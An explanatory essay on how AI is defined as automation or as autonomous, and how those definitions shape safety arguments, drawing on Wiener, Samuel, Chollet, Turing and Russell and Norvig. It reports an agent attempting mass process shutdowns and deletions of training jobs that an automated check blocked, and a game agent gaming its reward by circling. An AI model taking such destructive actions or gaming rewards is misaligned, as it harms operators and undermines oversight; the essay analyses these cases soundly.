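# Whether AI must learn to be autonomous, and how defining AI as automation affects judgements of its safety

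## What automation, learning and autonomy mean

Automation is the use of a machine to do a task that a person would otherwise do, in a way the machine's makers specified by writing rules or supplying examples. Learning is a change in a system's behaviour caused by its own experience. The change can last for years or disappear when the program closes. Autonomy is harder to define, because roboticists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the word for several different properties, and a machine can have one without the others.

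People draw conclusions about AI's safety from how they define these terms. Some define AI as automation and infer that it cannot act dangerously on its own, since it only carries out what people specified. Others call a machine autonomous only if its own experience changes what it does, and they deny that present AI systems meet this condition. People in both groups sometimes add that software stops working unless someone maintains it. Their opponents call a system autonomous whenever it acts without human approval, however it came to behave as it does.

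*Automation and Autonomy* (Murphy, 2019), a set of robotics teaching slides, uses an industrial robot as its example of automation and a robot that explores Mars as its example of autonomy. In the factory, the engineers know everything relevant in advance, the parts arrive in the right position, and the robot repeats one plan with little or no sensing. On Mars, the robot meets ground that its makers could only estimate and cannot wait for instructions from Earth, so it has to make and revise plans as it goes. Murphy treats the two cases as ends of a range and adds that even the autonomous robot adapts only within the limits of its programming. Language models are hard to place on this range because their makers specify them through examples, which makes their work automation in the broad sense, yet they meet requests that nobody foresaw.

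### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a neural network that produces text. The network consists of many simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Together, the weights determine the network's output. Training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the rules by which the finished model answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training in stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

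This process usually ends when developers release the model. When a person uses the model, the computer runs their input through the weights but does not change the weights. Developers still improve their products by training models further, connecting them to databases of recent facts and releasing new versions, but they decide on and make any change to the weights.

A model alone only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a program around it, which engineers call scaffolding or a harness. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. The model outputs the name of a tool and instructions for using it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. This loop repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the program ends the loop.

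An agent here is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps towards a goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, even between two leading developers. OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists perception, planning, memory and execution as an agent's four capabilities, and does not include changes to the model's weights.

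AI models need a separate way to keep memory because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". An engineering post by Anthropic on long-running applications describes two remedies. In compaction, the program replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary and continues the same session. In a context reset, the program clears the whole window and starts a new agent, which continues the work from a file that the previous agent left.

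Suppose a software company runs a coding agent of this kind overnight. At six, an engineer asks it to repair the failing tests in the company's billing program. The agent's weights are fixed. It can edit files and run commands without approval, and it keeps a notes file that it reads at the start of every session. At nine, it finds that the payment tests fail unless it first restarts the test database, and it records this in the notes. At eleven, the context window is full and the agent's software opens a new session. The agent reads the notes, restarts the database before running the payment tests, and continues the repairs. In the morning, the engineer finds a finished set of changes to review.

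The company is invented, but the arrangement is common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a customer called Nuro runs research agents overnight that return finished work for review by morning. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its paid plans have run by default without a person approving each action. Instead, an automated check examines every proposed action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval, so an agent running overnight would have to wait until someone responded.

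### Four levels of adaptation

The coding agent's behaviour changed between seven in the evening and midnight, but its weights stayed the same. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing systems that change after release, provides terms for this. It sorts systems by what changes.

A frozen system carries nothing over from one query to the next. A bare model that answers single, unconnected questions is frozen.

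An in-context system accumulates information during a session and uses it in later responses, but loses it when the session ends. Any chatbot that takes account of the user's earlier messages works at this level.

A storage-based system also has an external store, which it can write to and read from in later sessions, but its weights still do not change. Examples include chatbots with memory features and agents that edit their own files. In May 2026 Anthropic added a more elaborate example called "dreaming", in which agents review recent work and pick out memories worth keeping for later tasks (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). At launch, Anthropic offered dreaming as a research preview to developers who requested access (*New in Claude Managed Agents*).

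A parameter-based system changes its weights, or how its parts connect, in response to what it encounters in use, and the change persists. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe such weight changes as still under research, whereas in-context adaptation and memory features are already widely used.

A system can work at several levels at once, as the coding agent does when it uses both its session and its notes. Stored memories and weight changes can be private to one user or shared by all users. If they are shared, one customer's experience changes what every other customer gets. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off training ordered by a user and new versions released by the developer, because in neither case does the system continuously adapt to its own experience. A developer who replaced its model every month would therefore not have a parameter-based system in their sense, even though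 the weights would change.

Their formalism is short. Let *x* be the input and *z* the internal state, which covers everything inside the system that bears on its answer: weights, the text of the session so far, stored memories. The system draws its output *y* at random from a probability distribution, p(· | *z*, *x*), which gives the chance of each possible output for that state and that input. After each turn an update rule, U, produces a new state from the old one, the input, the output and whatever feedback *r* comes back from the environment:

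new *z* = U(*z*, *x*, *y*, *r*)

In a frozen system, *z* keeps its starting value, so the distribution depends only on *x*. At the other levels, experience can change *z*, and the levels differ in which part of *z* it can change.

For the coding agent, *z* has three parts: the weights, the session text and the notes. The weights stay constant all night. The session text grows with every command, then shrinks to almost nothing when a new session opens at eleven. The notes also grow, but they carry over to the new session. Let *x* be the instruction to run the payment tests. At seven in the evening the notes are empty, and the most likely output is a command that runs the tests at once. At midnight the notes contain the line about the database, and the most likely output is a command that restarts it. The input and the weights are the same, but the output distribution is different. A system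 with fixed weights is therefore not necessarily frozen, and an argument that treats the two as equivalent is missing a step.

Because outputs are random draws, an agent may answer the same question differently on two occasions without having learned anything. Learning shifts the distribution of outputs, which an observer can only establish by asking many times. An agent also shapes its own experience, since the command it issues now determines the text it receives next. Two copies of one model that start the night on different programs can behave differently by morning, even if no developer has changed either one. The notation does not measure how much a change of state is worth, so one line about a database and a new professional skill both count as changes in *z*.

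### Four senses of autonomy

Operational autonomy is acting without a person approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy similarly, as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) points to similar wording in the European Union's AI Act. Autonomy comes in degrees. At the top of the scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a system performs all its tasks without oversight or control. Users largely decide how autonomously an agent operates. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The default at the time was to approve every action manually, so these users had changed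 a setting.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook uses an experience-based sense of autonomy, in which a system's behaviour depends more on its own experience than on its designer's prior knowledge. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites a related distinction by Shrestha: automated AI is a product of design or coding, while autonomous AI makes decisions by itself and learns from its environment. Shrestha's definition of autonomous AI combines deciding and learning, but a system can do one without the other. The textbook definition is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure whether experience or design has more influence on behaviour.

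Goal autonomy means setting one's own goals rather than pursuing given ones. It is the closest of the four to the philosophical meaning of "autonomy", a word that comes from the Greek for giving oneself the law. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces this idea to Kant and calls it strong autonomy. The paper defines weak autonomy as the ability to choose the means to a goal that comes from outside.

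In practice, means and goals are hard to separate. In Anthropic's work on long-running applications, a person asked in one sentence for a program for making retro video games. A planning agent expanded the request into a specification with 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work, so the system supplied most of the goal's content. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) rejects the origin of goals as a test of autonomy and defines an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over its behaviour. An agent pursuing an assigned goal would therefore be autonomous if its owner had given up all authority over it, but an agent that invents its own goals would not be if its owner kept that authority.

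Self-sufficiency is the ability of AI systems to keep running and reproducing without any human labour. It concerns electricity, chips, repairs and replacements, so it applies to whole collections of machines and hardly at all to a single night's task. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) lists self-sufficiency and self-directedness among the things autonomy depends on. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes operational self-sufficiency from autonomy, because an agent can be self-sufficient while someone else has authority over what it does.

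No one of these properties guarantees another. A garden sprinkler on a timer runs all summer without approval and learns nothing. A diagnostic program could update its weights after every patient and still do nothing until a doctor signs off its suggestion. Lassiter and Bent likewise treat learning and autonomy as separate dimensions of an agent, each with its own tests. The overnight coding agent has a mixed record:

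| Sense of "autonomous" | Does the coding agent meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Yes | Nobody approves its commands between evening and morning |
| Experience-based | In part | Its session and notes change what it does, but the weights still account for most of its behaviour |
| Goal | No | The engineer chose the goal and the agent chose the steps |
| Self-sufficiency | No | People supply the electricity, the servers and the repairs |

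The second row is open to dispute. Someone who counts only weight changes as learning would enter a plain "no", while someone who counts training as part of the system's own experience might enter "yes", since almost everything the agent does comes from training.

A speaker who does not say which row they mean can easily switch from one sense of "autonomous" to another. Suppose someone argues that the coding agent has fixed weights, is therefore not autonomous, and therefore cannot wreck the company's systems overnight unless a person tells it to. The first step uses the experience-based sense, but the last needs the operational sense. An agent can issue a destructive command overnight whether or not its weights ever change. Anthropic describes a similar incident from its own staff's use of Claude Code. During a long session, the agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand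 groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of chips. The automated check stopped it. People can also make this mistake starting from the operational sense, by arguing that an agent worked all night without approval, is therefore autonomous, and must therefore have aims of its own.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines autonomy operationally, as a property of how people build and deploy a system, and assumes nothing about consciousness. It holds that the consequences for safety depend on which actions are available to the system and how much harm an error would do. This definition fits dangers such as errors by a system that handles billing. Someone who worries that a system will drift away from the behaviour its developers tested has more reason to ask about learning, and someone who worries about machines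 that outlast human control has to ask about self-sufficiency. Assessing arguments that present systems are safe or unsafe therefore requires identifying which sense of autonomy matters for each danger and checking that the argument keeps to one sense throughout.

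## The view that AI is automation and therefore not autonomous

In 1960, many people already believed that a machine cannot act on its own because everything that comes out of it was put in by people. Two scientists argued about this belief in the journal *Science* that year. Several later writers have reached similar conclusions about modern AI, often for similar reasons.

### Wiener and Samuel on learning machines

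Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the belief entirely. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. He thought the belief led people to the comforting conclusion that they could step in and correct a machine at any time. He argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, which makes them both effective and dangerous.

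His main example was the checkers programs of IBM. A simple game-playing program looks at features of a position, such as the pieces gained or lost and how freely the remaining pieces can move. It multiplies each feature *f* by a number *w* for its importance, adds up the results, and chooses the move with the highest total:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

If the numbers never change, the program plays rigidly and an opponent can find tricks that beat it every time. A learning program occasionally stops playing and works out from the record of past games which numbers would have best fitted the won games. It then uses those numbers, so the old tricks may fail. According to Wiener, such programs could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control", even though people had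 chosen the features.

Most of the dangers Wiener described come from speed and badly stated purposes, and do not require a machine to want anything. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games could win on points while sacrificing national survival, if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. An off switch is not enough in such cases, because the operator also has to know in time that something is wrong. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with healthy muscles who falls over because his nerves do not transmit the position of his limbs.

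He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He thought more capable machines would bring closer the takeover that the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the previous century.

Arthur Samuel of IBM replied that September. He had written a checkers program that learned, so he had no reason to dispute Wiener's account of what such programs could do. In his paper on the program, Samuel reports that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. The program started with the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter. Samuel did not specify how much each feature counted or whether it was good or bad for the player.

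Samuel denied that any of this made the machine independent. In his reply, the core of which is reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, apart from occasional malfunctions. In his view, the intentions it seems to have are those its programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by rules the programmer also specified.

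The checkers program shows what he meant. Suppose that after a night of play it favours moves that keep its pieces mobile. Nobody told it to do so, but Samuel set the aim of winning and wrote the procedure that turns a record of games into new numbers. In the notation used earlier for learning systems, experience changed the program's internal state *z*, while a person wrote the update rule U. On this account, learning adds steps between the programmer's intention and the machine's move, but the intention still comes from the programmer.

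Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or in the idea that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. This leaves out a view many philosophers hold, that human decisions have ordinary physical causes and people still have wills of their own. If they are right, showing that a machine's aims have outside causes does not prove that the aims are not its own. Proving that would also require showing that a programmer's influence differs in the relevant way from that of genes or upbringing.

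Samuel and Wiener were mostly answering different questions, though, so both can be right. Samuel asked where a machine's intentions come from, and Wiener mainly asked whether people can foresee what it will do and stop it in time. A passage reprinted by Creative Computing (1977) combines the two positions: a computer that thinks or learns will do so because of its program, but this does not mean the programmer can accurately predict its behaviour.

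Samuel held the same view in later writing. In a 1962 article, *Artificial Intelligence*, he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In a commentary written for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries "almost paranoid" and largely unjustified by events. He preferred Wiener's 1952 position that the dangers of machines come from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from an independent will. Samuel thought this conclusion still held, although computers had become far more complex since then.

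He was right that computers did a great deal of good in the intervening two decades and did not take control of anyone. But few computers of that period could take consequential actions without a person in between, so their record is weak evidence about machines that can. The sentence he quoted from 1952 is also compatible with most of what Wiener wrote in 1960. Wiener's bottle factory has no will, but it carries out its owner's mistake faster than the owner can notice it.

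### Chollet's three kinds of AI

In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, François Chollet made a modern version of Samuel's case in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*. Chollet, an AI researcher, created Keras, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. He thought science fiction had led the public to expect artificial minds with wills of their own, and he proposed a different way to classify the technology.

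Chollet uses "cognitive automation" to mean putting human concepts into software and using it for tasks that people normally do. Programmers can write the rules by hand, or they can fit a curve to many labelled examples, which is how Chollet describes training a neural network. The trained network answers new questions by interpolating between those examples. Chollet classed nearly all current AI as cognitive automation.

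Cognitive assistance uses the same technology to help a person perceive, think and decide. His example is an image generator built into a design program to support a designer's work. He thought AI's greatest potential lay in cognitive assistance, though few products had realised it.

Cognitive autonomy would mean artificial minds that thrive independently of people. They would set their own goals in an open-ended way, adapt to circumstances their creators had not anticipated, and perhaps have emotions or consciousness. Chollet regarded all of this as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

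Chollet explained the difference by comparing automation to a cartoon. An animator can draw every frame by hand or record an actor's movements with motion capture, just as a programmer can write rules or train a network on data. More realistic drawing and more scenes make a better cartoon, but the character still performs only the scenes that someone planned, whereas a living thing adapts to a future that nobody planned. Chollet argued that automation can likewise handle, at best, foreseeable variations of known tasks, while intelligence copes with unforeseen situations.

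He cited self-driving cars as evidence that this difference matters in practice. Companies had spent about $100 billion on them over ten years, roughly half the cost of the Apollo programme after inflation, and had produced driverless cars that could handle a controlled subset of driving situations in San Francisco and Phoenix. Even this had required more than extra data and larger networks. It had also taken years of engineering and millions of lines of human-written code, because engineers have to plan for each situation that a system cannot adapt to by itself.

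He concluded that people should expect AI to spread into every industry, with results in proportion to the work invested. They should not expect current technology to "suddenly become autonomous", develop a will and take over the world. He wrote that better automation would still be automation, just as better clocks do not lead to a time machine.

The essay is stronger than a bare appeal to definitions because Chollet separates his categories by whether a system can cope with situations its makers did not plan for, which anyone can check. His account of the cost of self-driving cars also fits the claim well.

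But "cognitive autonomy" combines several properties that a system could have separately, including experience-based autonomy, goal autonomy and something close to self-sufficiency. The self-driving example concerns only adaptation, so it does not show whether a system that adapted would also acquire its own goals. The category also omits operational autonomy, which driverless cars already have. A driverless car can injure someone whether or not it could thrive independently of people. Chollet's conclusion therefore applies to machines that rebel, but it does not address how much harm a machine can do with no aims beyond its assigned task.

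### What Chollet has said since 2022

Chollet's public statements since the essay have mostly been about adaptation. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, has collected several of them. In February 2024 Chollet still described language models as "a big curve fit to a very large dataset". He wrote that they worked by memorisation and interpolation, which is enough for a known task that resembles the training data.

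His assessment changed that December, when OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles he had designed to test problem-solving in unfamiliar situations. He wrote that o3 adapted to novel tasks in a way that no earlier model in the GPT family had, and that everyone needed to update their intuitions about AI. He speculated that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, each of which works like a small program written in ordinary language, until it finds one that solves the puzzle. A month later he wrote that passing the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability beyond memorised skill, but gives little indication of how much.

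Chollet wrote in his 2022 essay that AI could not adapt to situations it was not designed for. Two years later, he said that one system, o3, had some ability to do so. He could still defend the essay's forecast, which was about extrapolating the systems of 2022, by arguing that o3's search was a new ingredient, and Willison was unsure whether o3 still counted as a language model. But if developers can add the missing ingredient within two years, the limits of "current technology" give little reassurance about later technology.

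In 2026 Chollet again stressed what models lacked. His new test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple video games without instructions. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said models did badly on it because they relied on memorisation and retrieval, which left them "lost" in a game unlike any they had seen. To do well, they would need to build small models of cause and effect and apply what they learned on one level to the next. He added that even a near-perfect score would not amount to human-level ability, since each game takes minutes to learn and a person goes on learning for decades.

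Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported him as saying that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). He and his colleagues define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But a commenter on Hacker News quoted a February 2026 post in which he expected scores to "go up fast" if the large laboratories targeted the test directly. A high score could therefore reflect either a general ability to adapt or a lot of preparation for this kind of game.

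The rise came in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored almost full marks under one of two testing arrangements. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, described how the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. The foundation called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that Astra is AGI. Chollet reviewed the post before publication, which suggests he broadly accepts it, although he did not publish it as a personal statement.

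Astra's success is much stronger evidence of an ability to adapt than of an ability to set goals. Players of ARC-AGI-3 must work out each game's goal, but the designers fixed that goal in advance. ARC Prize points out that the games are closed-ended and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Chollet's definition of autonomy, by contrast, requires a system to set its own goals in an open-ended way.

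The Decoder reports that Chollet's own laboratory, Ndea, also aims to create AI that handles entirely new challenges with little extra training and improves itself through experience. In the later statements described here, Chollet does not withdraw his conclusion that the AI of 2022 would not develop a will and take over. But his argument in the essay relied on automation's inability to adapt as its main difference from autonomy, and he no longer describes that inability as total.

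### Mueller, Bender and Hanna

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls AGI an unscientific myth in his paper *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He traces the myth to the belief that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, the habit of attributing desires and a drive for self-preservation to machines, and the assumption that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power.

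Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, an account of the paper from Mueller's university, gives his main example. An AI system playing a boat-racing video game found that it could score more points by going in circles than by winning the race. Mueller attributes this to a flaw in the human-designed reward and sees no sign that the machine had a will of its own. He adds that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong. He also argues that AI depends on people for power and equipment, a version of the maintenance argument that needs separate treatment.

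Mueller's earlier *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) rejects "AI" as a useful label for what governments are trying to regulate. In his view, they are really trying to regulate a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software.

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, reject the label for a different reason. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) treats "AI" as a marketing term that covers a mixture of unrelated technologies and helps companies oversell them. Bender has recommended saying "automation" instead, because the word leads people to ask what task a company is automating, who benefits, and who is accountable when the system fails. For example, "the insurer automated its claims decisions" names the company responsible, which "the AI rejected her claim" leaves out.

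All of these writers take some dangers of AI seriously. Bender and Hanna worry about employers who use automation to replace workers or make their jobs worse, and about public bodies that hand decisions about people's lives to unreliable software. They regard predictions of a machine takeover as part of the same hype that sells the products. Mueller wants regulators to deal with particular uses through existing institutions, such as copyright law for collecting training data and the Food and Drug Administration for medical systems. He fears that the AGI myth will lead to sweeping and possibly authoritarian control over information technology in general. Chollet, in a November 2023 post that Willison quotes, named reckless deployment of harmful applications and monopolistic behaviour by some providers as the two things that might need regulation. He thought limiting the size of models made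 no more sense than limiting the size of databases.

Chollet's essay treats mass unemployment as a fear from around 2015 that had not come true, whereas harm to workers is central for Bender and Hanna. But both argue, without relying on any forecast, that talking about a system as an independent actor makes it easier for the company that built it and the organisation that uses it to avoid blame. This is a good reason to keep asking who is responsible, but it does not establish how the system will behave, because a company can be fully accountable for a machine that it failed to control.

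*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote from AI as Normal Technology, takes a related position. It defends treating AI as a normal technology unless there is a sharp break, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves. Chollet's comparison with clocks and time machines has no such exception because it places automation and intelligence in different categories.

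### Automating a task and building an intelligence

Katja Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, questions the habit of calling any technology that replaces human thought "artificial intelligence". Someone who toasts bread over a fire has to watch it and keep adjusting its position, whereas a toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable heat source for the right time. A person cleaning an oven identifies different kinds of dirt and plans how to remove them, while a self-cleaning oven cleans itself by getting very hot. Carving a chocolate rabbit takes knowledge of rabbits and skill with a knife, but a mould makes one by its shape, and nobody would call the mould intelligent.

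Grace's explanation is partly economic. People have flexible intelligence available for all sorts of problems, so they use it first. When the same problem keeps coming up, it can be worth paying for an inflexible tool that is exactly right for it.

Her examples support the point made by Chollet and the others that a machine can take over work that used to require thought without doing any thinking. But they also show that the word "automation" describes what happens to a job, not how the machine does it. A robot that could look at any animal and carve it in chocolate would replace the same worker as the rabbit mould, and both would count as automation, but only the robot could serve a customer who asked for a giraffe. So knowing only that a system automates a task is not enough to infer that it cannot adapt.

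This is a bigger problem for some versions of the view than for others. Bender's recommendation about wording does not depend on how a system works, so Grace's examples don't undermine it. Chollet's definition, however, specifies a mechanism, which is encoding human concepts and interpolating between examples. His argument can therefore succeed only for systems that work that way, and his own remarks about o3 describe a system that seems to do more.

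### Automation that does what nobody intended

Even a system with no goals of its own can do things its makers never wanted. This is easiest to see when people specify a task by examples. Suppose a shop trains a program to approve refunds, using a thousand past decisions by its staff. In those records, honest customers happened to write short messages and dishonest ones long messages, so "approve honest claims" and "approve short claims" fit the examples equally well. The program may learn to approve short claims, which nobody at the shop intended, and then give a refund to anyone who writes a short lie.

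Samuel's account fits this case poorly. He described intentions that the programmer states in advance and others that the machine derives by stated rules. The shop's staff never stated the rule about short messages, although it came from their examples and training procedure. One can still say that nothing came out that had not gone in, but only by counting patterns that nobody noticed as part of what went in. The claim then no longer assures people that the machine will do what they want.

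Mueller's boat race raises the same difficulty. He is right that it gives no evidence of a will. The designers wanted the program to win the race but rewarded it for points, so it found a way to collect points. But Wiener warned about this failure in 1960, when he wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. Calling the failure a glitch correctly identifies its cause, but does not make the result less harmful when the program controls something more important than a boat race.

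Mueller's remedy, reprogramming, works well if somebody notices the fault in time and still has control of the machine. Both conditions are easy to meet with a video game, but harder when a program acts quickly and its actions are permanent. The Claude Code agent that endangered training jobs at Anthropic did not need a will to do so. If its deletions had gone through, changing its instructions afterwards would not have restored the lost work.

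## The view that a machine is autonomous only if it learns

Samuel's claim that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it was more than a century old when he made it. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Many people accept this about ordinary programs but make an exception for machines that learn. On their view, a machine acts for itself only when what it does depends on its own experience as well as its designer's foresight.

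### Lovelace's objection and Turing's child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered Lovelace partly by pointing out that machines often surprised him. He admitted that this was usually because he had calculated carelessly. But he thought philosophers and mathematicians tended to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, and so underrated how much people can learn from a machine that works them out. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to study its outputs and predict the result for an untried number. The program did not learn, so a machine can be unpredictable to observers even when its rules never change.

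Turing's other answer concerned learning. The physicist Douglas Hartree had written in 1949 that Lovelace's remark did not rule out electronic equipment that learns, although the machines of her day did not seem able to. Turing agreed and added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that learned.

Turing also had a practical reason for wanting machines to learn, which was that programming them by hand would take too long. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty or so people working at this rate would need fifty years to program a machine that could pass for a human in conversation. He suggested instead writing a program that simulated a child's mind, and then educating it. The child machine would be like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. A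 reward would make it more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment less likely. Since rewards and punishments carry little information, the teacher would also need to give it orders in some symbolic language. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he did not consider the experiment a success.

This proposal seems paradoxical, because if a computer's rules already describe how it will react to every possible history, it is unclear how they can change. Turing replied that the rules that change are lesser ones, valid only for a time, and he suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. A constitution can stay the same while the laws made under it change. In the notation used earlier for learning systems, the update rule U stays fixed and the internal state *z* changes.

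A defender of Lovelace can say that people still wrote U and chose the lessons. Turing also answered this objection, arguing that nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed that a teacher planted. He also expected that a learning machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, so a machine could owe everything to its teachers without their understanding how it works.

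Turing's learner does not choose its own goals, however. Its education gives it new abilities and new reasons to obey. In his example, the machine records as established facts that the teacher has told it to do its homework and that everything the teacher says is true. It combines these facts and starts the homework.

### Russell and Norvig's textbook definition

Most AI students learn the definition of autonomy from a textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the first edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) called a system autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". They imagined a clock manufacturer who knows that a customer will travel to Australia on a particular date and builds in a mechanism to reset the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time on arrival, but the intelligence would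 seem to belong to the manufacturer.

Later editions of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* define autonomy negatively. In the third edition (2010), the chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes an agent as lacking autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge "rather than on its own percepts", meaning what it senses. The fourth edition (2020) changes the ending to "its own percepts and learning processes". A simple machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that sucks whenever it senses dirt, can rely on its own percepts without ever learning. The 2010 wording could allow it a little autonomy, but the 2020 wording makes that harder to justify.

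The surrounding text has stressed learning from the start, though. Russell and Norvig described an agent that stores everything it has sensed and looks up the right action in a huge table that its designer filled in. They held that this agent has no autonomy, although it constantly uses what it has sensed, because the designer has already worked out every action.

Russell and Norvig also pointed out that such a table can describe any agent, including one that learns, because an agent's behaviour depends only on what it has sensed so far. An unchanging table therefore does not by itself deprive a machine of autonomy. Autonomy depends on how much of the table the designers worked out in advance. A language model with fixed weights converts the text so far into an output by an unchanging procedure, but this does not by itself rule out autonomy, because nobody who trains the model works out its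 answers one by one.

The textbook's examples of creatures without autonomy are insects. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the way back, the beetle still makes the movements of plugging the nest. The later editions add the sphex wasp. The female digs a burrow, stings a caterpillar, drags it to the entrance and goes inside to check the burrow before bringing the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions, because it cannot learn that its plan is failing.

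Russell and Norvig regarded autonomy as good engineering, because an agent that works from built-in assumptions succeeds only while those assumptions hold. But in 1995 they called it "too stringent" to require complete autonomy from the beginning, and in later editions they wrote that one seldom requires it. An agent with no experience and no help from its designer would have to act at random. Evolution gives animals enough reflexes to survive until they have learned something, and designers can do the same for machines. With enough experience, an agent's behaviour can become effectively independent of the knowledge it started with.

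Even the textbook's ideal learner has experience-based autonomy without goal autonomy. The learning agent in the fourth edition has a part that acts, a part that improves the acting part, a part that proposes informative experiments, and a critic that judges how well the agent is doing. An automated taxi of this kind might try its brakes on different road surfaces, or learn from lost tips that passengers dislike violent turns. But the critic judges by a fixed performance standard, which the textbook treats as outside the agent because the agent must not adjust the standard to suit its own behaviour.

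Teachers do not always distinguish learning from the ability to refuse. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, repeats the 1995 definition and then adds that an autonomous agent can always say "no". The definition does not imply this, since an automated taxi can learn every street in the city without gaining the ability to refuse a passenger.

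The definition also has no direct bearing on harm. The wasp has almost no autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, but it still harms the caterpillar.

### Wang and Chollet on intelligence as adaptation

Some researchers define intelligence in a way that requires learning. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines it as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He has defended versions of this definition since the 1990s, including in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). "Insufficient" means that the system has limited processing power, that new problems can arrive at any moment and must be answered in time, and that these problems may be unlike any it has met before. A program that sorts a list by a proven method does not meet these conditions, however fast it is, because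 its designer has given it all the knowledge and resources it needs. Wang considers a system that adapts under these conditions intelligent even if it is still bad at most tasks.

François Chollet's essay on automation treats the inability to adapt as a mark of present AI. He had already proposed a way to measure adaptation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar amounts of practice at tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use to design tests, and did not claim that his was the only correct one.

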